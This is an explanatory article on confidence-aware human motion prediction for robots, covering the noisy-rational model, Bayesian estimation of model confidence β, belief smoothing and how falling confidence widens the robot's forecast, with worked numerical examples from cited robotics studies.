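# Confidence-aware human motion prediction for safe robot planning

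## Predicting a walking person from assumed goals

Confidence-aware human motion prediction is a way for robots to forecast where a nearby person will move next. The robot assumes that the person is heading more or less directly for a known destination, and as it watches, it checks how well that assumption explains the person's movements. When the assumption explains them poorly, the robot predicts a wider range of possible movements and keeps a greater distance. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, described the method in 2018, using a small drone flying near a pedestrian. Later work applies it to cars and to ground robots that move among several people.

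*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a quadcopter, a four-rotor drone, that has to cross a room while someone walks through it. The room is 3.66 m square and 2 m high. The quadcopter flies at up to 0.25 m/s in each direction, and the person either stands still or walks at about 1 m/s, so the robot cannot rely on dodging at the last moment. The robot's model includes the person's destination and predicts a straight path to it. However, the model does not include some coffee spilt on the floor, and the person steps round it. Because the model gave that sidestep very little probability, the robot's planned path runs close to the person. In *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy (2022) describes a version in which the two collide.

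### The noisy-rational model

The robot uses a very simple model of the person, whose state x is a position on the floor. An action u is a heading that the person keeps for one short time step Δt. At walking speed v, the person moves a distance vΔt in the direction u. The person can turn on the spot, and the model does not include the robot's position.

The goal set is the robot's list of places a person may be heading for. For the quadcopter, these are a few places in the room that people often visit. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a grocery store, where the goal set contains the locations of the items on sale.

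To compare actions the robot needs a number for how well each of them serves a given goal g from the present position. This is the action value, Q. For someone who wants to walk as short a way as possible, Fisac and colleagues use

Q(x, u; g) = −(length of the step) − (distance left to g after the step).

Suppose the goal is 4 m straight ahead and one step covers 1 m. A step forward leaves 3 m to go, so Q = −1 − 3 = −4. A step directly sideways leaves about 4.12 m and scores −5.12, and a step backwards scores −6.

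People do not always take the best step, and the noisy-rational model turns these values into probabilities that allow for this:

P(u | x; β, g) = exp(β Q(x, u; g)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′; g)),

where the sum runs over every action u′ open to the person. In short, P is proportional to exp(βQ), so better actions are exponentially more likely. The coefficient β sets how strongly the model favours them. If the walker in the example has only four headings to choose from, the formula gives these probabilities:

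| Step | Q | β = 0.05 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −4 | 26% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| Left or right, each | −5.12 | 25% | 18% | about 0.001% |
| Backward | −6 | 24% | 8% | practically 0 |

When β is near zero, the goal hardly matters and the person might go anywhere, while a very large β means the person takes the best step every time. Economists and psychologists usually call β the rationality coefficient. Fisac and colleagues call it model confidence, because a person who avoids a puddle that is missing from the robot's model is not being irrational.

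With a large β, the model gives a detour around the spill a very low probability. A step at 45 degrees to the straight line leaves 3.37 m to go, only 37 cm more than a step forward. But at β = 10 the diagonal step is about 40 times less likely, because the ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp(β × the difference in Q). A detour takes several such steps, and their small probabilities multiply. A value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of Q. Measuring the room in centimetres would require dividing β by 100 to get the same forecast.

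The formula above oddly gives standing still a Q of −4 in the example, the same as walking forward, because standing still adds no penalty now and leaves the whole distance for later. Lu and colleagues use a different Q, the squared distance to the goal plus the squared size of the action, all negated. As printed, their formula uses the distance from where the shopper stands now, which is the same for every action, so it cancels out of the probabilities. Presumably they mean the distance after the step.

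When there are several possible goals, the robot also needs a belief about which one the person has in mind. It starts from a prior, its first guess at the probability of each goal. After each step it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each goal's probability by the probability of the observed action given that goal, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The robot turns this belief into a forecast several seconds ahead by repeatedly applying the motion model and the noisy-rational formula.

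### Where the model comes from

The formula is older than its use on drones. Bajcsy notes that it is a special case of Luce's choice rule, from mathematical psychology, in which the chance of picking an option is its weight divided by the weights of all the options together. Cognitive scientists have used it to explain how people read each other's intentions. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, proposed that an observer carries a rough model of how goals produce movements and runs it backwards, from the movements to the goal. Their β governs how often a person strays from the best path "for unexplained reasons". (They also charge the person for standing still, which removes the tie in the quadcopter's Q.)

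They tested three versions of the idea against the judgments of people who watched an animated "alien" move among three marked goals and rated which goal it was after. One version gave the alien a single fixed goal, another allowed a stop on the way, and another let the goal change at any moment. In the first experiment, with 16 participants and 100 animations, the single-goal version reached a correlation of at most 0.83 with the ratings, against 0.98 for changing goals. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole path and then judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.60 for the single-goal version and 0.95 for changing goals. The simplest version, a person with one known goal plus noise, therefore matched human observers worst. These experiments are evidence about how people interpret movement, not about how pedestrians actually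 walk.

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, applied the approach to robots that share space with walkers. They too assumed that people move efficiently towards destinations, but they learned the cost of a path from observed behaviour, as a function of features of the surroundings, instead of specifying it by hand. The learned cost still applies when the furniture is moved, or in a different building. The robot can also weigh its own travel time against the disturbance it causes. A cost of this kind could in principle include wet floor, but the robot would still have to detect the spilled coffee.

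Bajcsy sorts predictors of human movement into four families, including goal models like these. Physics-based predictors extend the present motion, for instance at constant velocity, and tend to miss longer-term purposes. Pattern-based predictors, such as neural networks, learn from large collections of recorded movement and can fail in situations unlike their training data. Robust predictors cover everything the person could do. Bajcsy regards goal models as more reliable than pattern-based predictors when the data are unfamiliar, but still very sensitive to whether the designer has chosen the right costs.

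### Four ways to be wrong

The designer may have left the real goal off the list. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot whose model included two goals while the person walked to a third, midway between them. Their person model was similar to the noisy-rational one, but headings followed a bell curve centered on the direction of each goal. The robot started with equal probabilities for the two goals, and because a walk straight down the middle is equally good evidence for both, further observation did not favor either. The robot never gave enough probability to the path straight ahead, and it and the person collided.

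An unseen obstacle causes a different sort of error, because the assumed goal may be correct. The person leaves the expected path near the spill and rejoins it afterwards, so the model is wrong for a few seconds and right for the rest of the walk. Bajcsy gives a similar example of a driver who swerves round a pothole. The Berkeley group's project page, *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence Based Human Predictions*, describes a bee entering the room, which is not quite an obstacle but has much the same effect on a forecast.

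Some people have no fixed destination. Fisac and colleagues mention someone looking for a mislaid object and someone pacing during a phone call, and Lu and colleagues mention a person who suddenly stops to check a phone. Adding more places to the goal set does little for these cases. Letting the goal change, as Baker and colleagues did, can handle a person who drops one errand for another if both errands are in the goal set, but it helps less with pacing.

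A wrong prior over known goals is the mildest of the four. One setting of the model is right, but the robot initially gives it too little probability, which evidence can correct. Strictly speaking, this is not misspecification, where no setting describes what the person is doing. Suppose the robot starts at nine to one in favour of the wrong door, and each step it observes is three times likelier under the right one. The odds are even after two steps and nine to one in favour of the right door after four. The danger is that the robot may act on the wrong prediction before then.

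### Trusting the model or guarding against everything

The simplest policy is to trust the forecast by fixing β at a high value and planning around the narrow band of places where the person should be. This works well while the person walks straight to a known goal, and the robot can take a short path close by. But it also leads to the collision at the coffee spill, because the robot leaves no room for the forecast to be wrong.

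At the other extreme, the robot ignores the assumed goals and guards against every movement the person could make. It uses the forward reachable set, which contains every state the person could reach within a given time using a given set of actions. Bajcsy formally defines the set for a single moment, so a state x′ belongs to the set for time t if at least one sequence of actions takes the person from x to x′ in exactly that time. For the walker, who can turn freely, the set is a disc around the present position with radius v × t. If the robot's path never comes within collision range of the disc for the corresponding moment, no route the person chooses can cause a collision, provided the person keeps to the assumed speed and the robot allows for errors in following its own path.

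In a small room, this leaves the robot almost no space to plan in. At 1 m/s, the disc is 4 m across after two seconds, wider than the 3.66 m room. If the person starts in the middle, the disc covers every corner after about 2.6 seconds, and in that time the quadcopter can move roughly 65 cm in any one direction. Climbing does not help, because Fisac and colleagues count the robot as too close whenever it is inside a square with 0.3 m sides centred on the person, at any height. In one of Bajcsy's comparisons, a robot that planned this way had to leave the room; if it cannot leave, it may freeze. More fundamentally, the precaution is excessive because it guards against the person walking backwards into the robot as much as walking to the door, and it ignores the robot's ability to take evasive action later.

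Fisac and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and "liveness", the robot's ability to get anything done. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, measured it in a driving simulation. An autonomous car has to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, and the driver of an oncoming car may go straight on or turn left too. A planner that guarded against both manoeuvres throughout kept an average gap of 0.73 m at the closest point, but ended on average 6.88 m short of its goal. Another guarded against both for only a third of a second, long enough for three or four observations, and then planned for only one. When its prior favoured the driver's true manoeuvre, it ended 5.13 m short, with a gap of 0.19 m. When the prior favoured the wrong one, the average gap was −1.55 m, meaning the cars overlapped. They also overlapped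 with an even prior, where the gap was −0.76 m.

Bajcsy and colleagues took a better approach than either extreme. They calculated the longest time the car could need to become 90% sure of the manoeuvre, even if the driver behaved as ambiguously as the model allowed, and had the planner guard against both possible manoeuvres until then. The average gap stayed between 0.54 and 0.58 m whatever the prior. The car ended 2.33 m from its goal with a correct prior and 5.25 m with an incorrect one, so an incorrect prior now reduced progress instead of causing a crash. Results varied a great deal between runs, with standard deviations often larger than the average gap, so the difference between 0.73 and 0.55 m may mean little. The difference between a positive gap and a 1.5 m overlap is large enough to take seriously.

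But the calculation assumes that the driver wants one of the two listed manoeuvres. If the real goal is missing, the robot may wait the full time and then assign a high probability to the wrong goal. Or it may never assign a high probability to any goal, like the robot with two goals and a person walking between them. The robot needs a way to detect that none of its listed goals explains what the person is doing. Fisac and colleagues use β for this, and have the robot estimate it from the person's movements instead of fixing it in advance.

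## Model confidence and how it is estimated

Fisac and colleagues kept the noisy-rational formula but used its coefficient, β, to measure how well the model currently fits a person's behavior, rather than how rational the person is. β should therefore drop near the coffee spill and recover beyond it. Rationality would be a trait of the person, which a designer could measure in advance and a robot could estimate more accurately the longer it watched. Because the model's fit varies, Bajcsy treats β as a hidden quantity that changes over time and that the robot has to keep estimating.

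Some work still uses the older reading. *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality* (2024) describes an automated vehicle that also updates such a coefficient during an encounter, but the coefficient represents the pedestrian's own degree of rationality. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) apply the newer reading to robot arms that learn a task when a person guides or pushes them, in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies it to a learned predictor.

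Repairing the model instead can be difficult because the robot's sensors may never detect the coffee. Fisac and colleagues also warn that refitting a model to scarce data risks overfitting, or treating quirks of a few observations as general rules. By contrast, β is a single number that a robot can estimate from a few steps. However, a low β indicates only that something is wrong with the model, so the robot needs other information to identify the problem.

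### Updating the belief

Suppose for now that the robot takes the goal g as known. It tracks the person's position and works out which action would have carried them from the last position to the present one. (Lu and colleagues point out that the motion model has to allow this calculation, which a simple walking model does.) The noisy-rational formula then gives the probability of that action for each value of β, and the robot applies Bayes' rule to β as it does to goals:

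new b(β) = P(u | x; β, g) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′, g) b(β′),

where b is the belief and the sum runs over all the values β′ that the robot considers. In principle β can be any number from zero upwards, but the robot has to finish the update before the next observation arrives. Fisac and colleagues use a list of about ten values on a logarithmic scale, and Bajcsy uses five.

For example, a person might be 10 m from the goal, walking in 1 m steps with four headings to choose from. The robot considers β = 0.05, 1 and 10 and starts with a belief of one third in each. The person then steps sideways, which has a probability of 25% at β = 0.05, 19% at β = 1 and about 0.003% at β = 10. After rescaling, the robot's beliefs are 57%, 43% and under 0.01%. This single step nearly rules out β = 10 but barely helps the robot distinguish between 0.05 and 1.

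Suppose the person then walks directly towards the goal, with the distance to it fixed at 10 m to keep the arithmetic simple. A direct step has a probability of 54% at β = 1 and almost 100% at β = 10, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of β = 10 by about 1.84. Because the sidestep left those odds at roughly 6,900 to one against, β = 10 becomes as probable as β = 1 only at the fifteenth direct step. By then, a real person would have walked well past the goal.

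Confidence recovers this slowly partly because the robot has so few values of β to choose from. A longer list lets it recover in stages. For example, if the list also contained β = 3, where a sidestep has a probability of about 4% and a direct step 92%, the robot would assign that value a probability of 61% after only four direct steps.

### Letting old evidence fade

The rest of the slowness comes from treating β as fixed, so that a step taken fifteen steps ago counts as much as the latest one. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by moving the belief slightly back towards equal probabilities between observations. Bajcsy gives an explicit rule. Before each new observation, the robot replaces its belief with

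(1 − ε) × (current belief) + ε × (starting belief),

where ε is the assumed chance that β has been drawn afresh since the last step. With ε = 0 the robot never forgets anything, and with ε = 1 it uses only the latest action. At ε = 0.1, the chance that β has stayed untouched halves about every 6.6 steps. (Bajcsy's thesis has the directions reversed in a few places, where a small ε supposedly makes the belief adapt faster and a misfit supposedly raises β. The formulas imply the opposite.)

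Here is the belief in β = 10 after the same sidestep, with and without smoothing:

| Direct steps since the sidestep | No smoothing | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.15% | 55% |
| 10 | 6% | 93% |
| 15 | 57% | 95% |

With smoothing, β = 10 becomes more probable than β = 1 at the fourth direct step instead of the fifteenth. The belief stops rising at about 95%, because the robot always allows that the fit may have just changed.

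The opposite order matters more for safety. Suppose the person takes twenty direct steps and then one step to the side. Without smoothing, the direct steps outweigh the sidestep, and the robot still gives β = 10 a probability of 96%. Its confidence falls sharply only after a second sidestep. With ε = 0.1, the first sidestep cuts the robot's belief in β = 10 from 95% to 0.1%.

Lu and colleagues give a belief update without a smoothing term. They reset the whole belief to equal probabilities whenever a person leaves a goal. This is sensible because someone who has just picked up the milk may go anywhere next, but it doesn't help when a person changes their mind halfway down the aisle.

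### When the goal is unknown too

A sidestep can mean that the model fits badly, or simply that the person is going to another goal on the list. To separate the two, the robot can hold a joint belief, with one probability for every pair of a β value and a goal:

new b(β, g) = P(u | x; β, g) b(β, g) / Σ P(u | x; β′, g′) b(β′, g′),

where the sum now runs over all the pairs. Add a second door to the example, 10 m to the person's left, and start with equal belief in all six pairs. The person steps to the left. For the door ahead this is a sidestep, but for the door on the left it is a direct step, so the left-hand door rises to 80%. β = 10 now has a total probability of 44%, more than either of the other values, after exactly the movement that cut it to under 0.01% when the robot knew of only one door.

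If the next step goes straight ahead, neither door explains both steps well, and the total probability for β = 10 falls to about 0.02%. The joint update therefore lets the robot detect when every goal on its list is a poor explanation. A belief about goals alone cannot do this because its probabilities must add up to one, however badly the goals fit.

The joint belief also lets confidence differ from goal to goal. Lu and colleagues give this as a reason not to treat β and the goal as independent. In one experiment they use five β values and 21 goals, so they update 105 pairs for each person. They store log probabilities because multiplying many small numbers soon causes rounding problems.

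For parameters that can take many values, such as the weights of a neural network, a table of pairs becomes impractical. Fisac and colleagues then reduce the computation by having the robot keep one running estimate of the other parameters, put it into the formula as if it were certain, and update only the belief about β. Their quadcopter estimates walking speed this way, by averaging recent measurements. A drop in β can also prompt the robot to re-estimate parameters that take too much computation to update at every step.

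The method that needs less computation blurs the distinction that the joint belief preserves. If the robot's running estimate of the goal is the door ahead and the person turns to the door on the left, the probability of β = 10 falls below 0.01%, as in the example with one door, even though the left door was already a candidate goal. The robot is then unnecessarily cautious until its goal estimate is corrected. Using a running estimate matters less for walking speed, since people's speeds vary within a narrow range.

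### Likely actions and a good fit

β makes a robot safer only if three conditions hold. First, a person whom the model describes well mostly takes actions to which the model assigns a high probability. Second, unlikely actions are a sign that the model is wrong. Third, a model that has fitted badly for the last few seconds tends to fit badly for the next few.

Good models make actions likely almost by definition, but only in a weak sense. In the example above, a person who follows the model exactly, with a true β of 1, still takes something other than the direct step 46% of the time. The robot will correctly estimate a β of about 1 and be cautious, even though it has the person's goal right and its model is perfect. This caution is appropriate because the person is hard to predict. For planning a path, it makes no difference whether the uncertainty comes from the walker or from a gap in the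 model, which is a good argument for the pragmatic reading of β.

The best direct evidence comes from robot arms, where experimenters can choose what the robot's model includes. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct one aspect of an arm's movement, such as how high it carried a cup above the table. They then computed β with and without that aspect in the robot's model. β was significantly higher when the aspect was included, and close to zero when it was not. Pushing an arm is a much more deliberate signal than stepping across a room, so the result applies only partly to pedestrians.

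A confident robot also relies on the converse, that likely actions show a good model, which is much less reliable. Suppose a person is walking to an unlisted desk, and a known door lies on the same line, 4 m ahead of them and 4 m before the desk. They walk directly towards the door at first, so the robot's confidence rises until they reach it. The first step past the door is no evidence in the four-heading example, because every heading from the door leaves the person 1 m away from it. Only the next step, which takes them further away, shifts the belief towards low values. Until then, they have moved exactly like someone going to the door, and no method that uses only past movement could have told the two apart.

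Bobu and colleagues had the same difficulty with their robot arm. They asked people to demonstrate keeping a cup away from the person's body, which was missing from the robot's model. Some demonstrations also happened to keep the cup away from a laptop, which was in the model, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people wanted to protect the laptop. For demonstrations that did not keep the cup away from the laptop, β was correctly low.

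### Unlikely actions and a bad fit

The method best handles a steady walk to an unlisted door. If the door is off to one side, every step towards it is a sidestep relative to the listed goal, and the belief shifts to low β within a step or two. But the robot cannot tell from β alone that this person is as purposeful as anyone else. At β = 0 each of the four headings has a probability of 25%, and no positive β makes a step away from the goal more likely than a step towards it. A person who walks in a straight line away from the listed goal therefore ends up with the same low β as one who wanders at random, although a few seconds of watching would make the straight walk easy to predict.

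Bad fits can also be too small to notice. If the unlisted door lies 20 degrees to one side of a listed goal 10 m away, a step towards the door is still about half as likely at β = 10 as a step straight towards the goal. The first few steps therefore look like ordinary noise, and the evidence builds up only as the person comes closer and the angle widens. Bobu and colleagues regard this confusion of a wrong model with slight noise as perhaps the biggest limitation of their approach. They expect it to get worse as models become richer, because a richer model is more likely to include a hypothesis that explains any given movement.

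Adding goals to the list makes it less likely that the person's real goal is missing, but it also makes a missing goal harder to detect. With 21 goals spread evenly around a person, neighbouring goals are about 17 degrees apart, so any heading is within 9 degrees of one of them. Under the quadcopter's Q, a step 8.5 degrees off the line to a goal 3 m away is only about 15% less likely than a direct one, even at β = 10. Almost any straight walk would therefore seem to fit one of the goals well.

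Another weakness is that the effect of a pause, such as stopping to read a phone, depends on how the designer wrote Q. Fisac and colleagues use a Q that gives standing still the same value as walking forward. If standing still is added to the four headings as a fifth action, each time step of the pause has a probability of 50% at β = 10 and 35% at β = 1. Ten such time steps multiply the odds in favour of β = 10 by about 33, and the robot becomes more certain that the person is heading for the door. A running average of walking speed would register the pause, which β does not. If Q penalises standing still, as in the model of Baker and colleagues, a long pause lowers β, and the robot treats a motionless person as unpredictable.

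Lu and colleagues had a related problem when their robot moved among several people. The forecasts filled most of the free space, which made the robot too conservative. Their remedy is separate from β. When the camera detects that a person is stationary, the robot assigns almost no probability to fast movements by that person. This is still dangerous if the person starts walking, because the forecast practically rules out normal walking speed until the camera detects the movement.

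β also cannot show whether the goal list or the noise model is wrong. People may well be heading for a listed goal but deviate from the direct line in ways that the exponential formula describes badly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the two problems. A robot that only has to keep its distance does not need this distinction, but a designer who wants to fix the model needs to know whether to add a door to the goal list or change the formula.

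### Recent misfit and the next few seconds

*Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a robot should use its model's current accuracy to decide how far to trust its future predictions. This is reasonable for many deviations from the model. Someone walking around a spill needs several steps to do it, and someone who has turned towards a door the model doesn't include will probably keep walking to it. Fisac and colleagues measured the distances their simulated robot kept and the time it took, which tests the assumption that current accuracy predicts future accuracy only in combination with the rest of the system.

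Pacing during a phone call is the clearest counterexample. The person might repeatedly take five steps away from a listed goal and then five steps back towards it. With the same three values of β, a fixed distance of 10 m, ε = 0.1 and equal initial beliefs, the belief in β = 10 is practically zero after the five steps away. It rises to 60% after three steps back towards the goal and to 86% after five. The person then turns round, so the robot's confidence is highest just before its forecast fails.

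The robot would do better here without smoothing. The steps away from the goal would count against β = 10 permanently, and by the end of the first full lap the robot would assign about 90% probability to β = 0.05. The right ε therefore depends on how long the model fits the person's behavior poorly. The robot should soon discard the evidence from a spill but keep the evidence from a phone call. Bajcsy leaves the choice of ε to the designer. A robot could in principle also maintain a belief about ε, but it would need to watch a person for several laps to learn anything about it.

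The same weakness appears at known goals. When a person walks directly to a listed goal, the robot's confidence in its model rises, but the person's next destination may not be on the list. The reset that Lu and colleagues use helps here because it lowers confidence before the first unlikely step. In general, β can fall only after the person has done something unexpected, so the robot must already be far enough away at that moment to allow for the delay.

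### Units, action lists and rapid measurements

β is meaningful only relative to the units of Q, so no single value indicates a good fit for every choice of Q. Even with Q fixed, the meaning of β can change from place to place. Lu and colleagues use the squared distance to the goal after the step. By that measure, a 1 m step straight toward the goal beats a 1 m sidestep by 20 when the goal is 10 m away, but by only 4 when it is 2 m away. At β = 0.5, one of the values in their grocery-store example, the direct step is about 22,000 times as likely as the sidestep at 10 m and 7 times as likely at 2 m. The same sidestep therefore lowers confidence sharply when the person is far from the goal and barely affects it when they are close.

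Bobu and colleagues accept that β has no universal scale but argue that the robot only needs to compare values within one model. They fix the overall size of the cost so that β alone controls how sharply the model favours good actions, use nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and suggest setting any alarm threshold with a few simulated examples. This works if the designer keeps the rest of the model unchanged, but it gives no basis for comparing β between robots with different models.

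The list of actions also affects the estimate. If the person in the worked example can choose among eight headings instead of four, β = 10 becomes as probable as β = 1 after 7 direct steps rather than 15, because going straight is stronger evidence of purpose when the person has more alternatives. Lu and colleagues use 96 actions.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) found that adding similar options changes people's choices less than the noisy-rational model predicts. Online participants saw a grid with equally short paths to the left and right of an obstacle, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there. Based on the first group's choices, the noisy-rational model predicts that the share going left would drop to 23%, but 41% went left. The paper's alternative model gives less weight to options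 that resemble each other. The problem is milder for a walker with evenly spaced headings, because the options are not concentrated in any one direction, but the designer still has to choose the β values and the action list together.

Rapid measurement is the most serious of these problems because it can create false confidence. The motion-capture system in the quadcopter experiments recorded positions about 235 times a second. The update multiplies probabilities as if every action were an independent choice, but people do not decide where to walk that often. In the worked example, one direct step raises the belief in β = 10 from a third to 55%. If the robot counted that step as ten identical actions, the belief would rise to 99.8%. Bajcsy lists the assumption of independent choices among the method's limitations and suggests that updating β can compensate for its inaccuracy but make the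 robot too cautious. In this case, however, the error makes the robot less cautious than the evidence justifies.

Smoothing with ε = 0.1 between the ten copies helps, but not enough, because the belief still reaches 94%. A robot can avoid most of the problem by updating less often, closer to how often people change direction. Very short intervals also change what β means. At 1 m/s, a person covers about 4 mm between two readings. Over that distance, even β = 10 makes going forward only about 4% likelier than going sideways, and an error of 2 mm in the measured position would turn the calculated heading by about 25 degrees. Lu and colleagues track people with a camera 30 times a second but make their forecasts in half-second steps. A designer who changes the interval has to choose β and ε again. Because ε is a chance per step, evidence at ε = 0.1 loses half its weight in under seven seconds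 with one update a second, and in under 0.7 seconds with ten.

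## How falling confidence widens the prediction

A low β makes the robot more careful only by changing its forecast. The robot plans using predicted occupancy, which is the probability that the person will be at each place at each future moment. It calculates this from its current belief about β and the person's goal, usually for the next few seconds, and recalculates it when a new measurement arrives.

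### From the belief to predicted occupancy

Suppose first that the robot considers only one value of β and one goal. It knows where the person is now. The noisy-rational formula gives the probability of each action from there, and the motion model gives the place to which each action leads. For the following step, the robot repeats the calculation from every place the person might have reached by then and weights each result by the probability of that place. Building on the recursion that Fisac and colleagues use, the probability of being at x′ one step after time τ is

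P(x′ at τ+1; β, g) = Σ P(x′ | x, u) P(u | x; β, g) P(x at τ; β, g),

where the sum runs over every place x and every action u. In the walking model, P(x′ | x, u) is 1 if action u leads from x to x′ and 0 if it does not, so the robot simply adds up all the routes that end at the same place.

If a person 10 m from the goal walks in 1 m steps with four possible headings and β = 1, the probability of two steps straight ahead is 0.545 × 0.546, or about 30%. The person can reach the spot one metre ahead and one metre to the right in two ways, by going forward and then right or right and then forward. Each route has a probability of just over 10%, so the total probability of reaching that spot is about 21%.

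The robot does this for every pair of β and goal, then averages the forecasts using its belief as the weights:

P(x at τ) = Σ b(β, g) P(x at τ; β, g).

With a single goal and the three values of β from the earlier examples, the probability that the person will be 2 m straight ahead after two steps is:

| Belief about β | 2 m straight ahead |
|---|---|
| Certain that β = 0.05 | 7% |
| Certain that β = 1 | 30% |
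| Certain that β = 10 | over 99.9% |
| One third for each value | 46% |
| After one sidestep (57%, 43%, 0.006%) | 17% |

One sidestep therefore cuts the probability of the direct route from 46% to 17%, with the rest spread over places to either side of the person and behind them. Fisac and colleagues illustrate the same effect with someone who walks to two known goals and then back to the starting point, which is not in the goal set. The forecast is narrow on the way to the known goals and spreads out on the way back.

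The robot's forecast can also widen when people's movement is affected by something the model deliberately leaves out. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) predicts each person's movement separately, ignoring how people affect one another. In its demonstration, two people had to walk around each other to reach their goals. As they did, both forecasts became less certain, and the two quadcopters gave them more room.

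### Why the belief stays fixed

The robot keeps its belief about β and the goal fixed while it predicts the person's motion. It could instead update that belief for each step the person might take and use the new belief to predict the next step, which Bansal and colleagues describe as branching on future observations. The number of possible histories would grow quickly, reaching 262,144 after nine steps with four headings and about 780 billion after six steps with the 96 actions that Lu and colleagues use.

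The branching is unnecessary if β and the goal stay the same throughout the forecast, because the average over complete forecasts already accounts for what the robot would have learned on the way. In the example with equal belief in the three values, updating after an imagined first step forward raises the probability of a second one from 60% to 76%. The probability of both steps is then 46%, which matches the figure in the table.

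This works only if each imagined person keeps one β and one goal for the whole forecast. If the robot drew a new pair from its belief at every step, the probability of two steps forward would fall to 0.60 × 0.60, or 36%. With two doors as possible goals, the imagined person would also keep changing doors and tend to drift between them. The equations that Lu and colleagues give for longer forecasts mix the pairs again at each step, but their algorithm draws a pair once and keeps it. They say they don't update the belief during the forecast because they calculate thousands of possible futures in parallel, and keeping the probabilities of all the pairs consistent across them is hard.

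β changes in reality, and the smoothing rule described earlier assumes that it does, so a forecast with a fixed β gives more certainty about the next few seconds than the robot's own assumptions justify. Suppose the robot gives β = 10 a probability of 95% and uses ε = 0.1. A forecast with a fixed β applies that 95% to all of the next six steps. If the forecast allowed for the same random changes as the belief update, the probability that β would be 10 at all six steps would be 63%.

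Replacing the whole belief with a single estimate causes a larger error. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) estimates a coefficient that works like β, then runs each forecast with its mean or most probable value. Suppose a robot gives β = 0.05 and β = 10 equal probability. A forecast made with the mean, about 5, gives a step forward a probability of 99%, while averaging the forecasts for the two values gives 63%. For five steps straight ahead, the probabilities are about 95% and 50%, so using the mean removes almost all of the robot's doubt about its model from the forecast.

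Even so, their method did well in simulation, where it predicted the movements of 500 targets that switched goals at random. The grid cell it rated most probable contained the target 61% of the time, compared with 55% when the coefficient was fixed at 4 and 34% or less when the method did not allow for changes of goal. Once the method allowed for those changes, estimating the coefficient gave no statistically significant benefit on a second measure, based on the probability forecast for the target's real position. Every target was heading for one of 45 listed goals, so these results do not show how well the method predicts a person whose goal is not on the list.

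### Random steps and steady walks

Someone walking steadily to a door that isn't among the model's listed goals is difficult to predict, because at low β the forecast consists of near-random steps. Such steps describe someone searching the floor for an earring reasonably well, but they don't describe steady walking.

Random steps partly cancel out. When each heading is independent of the last, the average squared distance from the start grows by 1 m² with every 1 m step. After nine steps it is 9 m², so the typical displacement is 3 m. A person who walks steadily to an unlisted goal covers 9 m in the same time. In general, the spread of a random walk is proportional to the square root of the number of steps, while the distance of a steady walk is proportional to the number of steps.

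| Steps of 1 m | Typical displacement, random steps | Distance, steady walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 4 | 2 m | 4 m |
| 9 | 3 m | 9 m |
| 16 | 4 m | 16 m |

Some random walks go further than is typical, but few go far enough. After nine steps with freely chosen headings, about 95% end within roughly 5 m of the start. With four headings, the probability that all nine steps go in one particular direction is 1 in 262,144. Raising β from zero to 0.05 hardly changes this. It adds a drift of about 2.5 cm per step towards the listed goal, or some 20 cm after nine steps, and that drift is in the wrong direction if the person is walking away from the goal.

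The forecast is much better over a short horizon. With β at zero and four headings, the probability of a straight walk in a given direction is 6% after two steps, 1.6% after three and 0.4% after four. The robot also makes a new forecast from the person's new position at every update, so it never has to rely on a nine-second forecast for the full nine seconds. The relevant horizon is the time the robot needs to get out of the way. The quadcopter needs two seconds to shift half a metre in any one direction, so the third and fourth steps matter for it.

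The length of a time step also affects how far the prediction spreads. A person who moves randomly at 1 m/s for nine seconds typically ends up 3 m from the start if they choose a heading once a second. With half-second steps the distance falls to 2.1 m, and with tenth-of-a-second steps it falls to 95 cm, because the person changes direction so often that the movements almost completely cancel. A person who walks steadily in one direction still covers 9 m. Lu and colleagues regard finer time steps as an advantage because they let a planner respond to small changes in behaviour. At low β, however, finer steps also shrink the area that the forecast covers, so a designer who shortens them without changing the model gets a robot that leaves less room for people whose behaviour the model does not explain.

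The random-step model has no inertia, so a person's velocity at one step has no influence on the next. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a pedestrian model with the same limitation and acknowledges that pedestrians with inertia would be more realistic, though the low speeds reduce the problem. By contrast, *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) describes a system that can predict people's motion by extending their present velocity, which gives "simple and effective estimates" without using goals.

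A robot could combine the two by adding to its list the explanation that the person will keep walking in the present direction. A steady walk to an unlisted door would then raise the robot's belief in this explanation rather than in low β. Bansal and colleagues studied a similar case, in which the robot must decide whether a person is walking almost straight in a fixed direction or picking headings entirely at random. Starting from a 90% belief in random movement, their simulated robot would need 3.2 to 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure that the person was walking straight, depending on how clearly the person did so. That is slow for a small room, although they deliberately chose an unfavourable starting belief.

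### A forecast inside the forward reachable set

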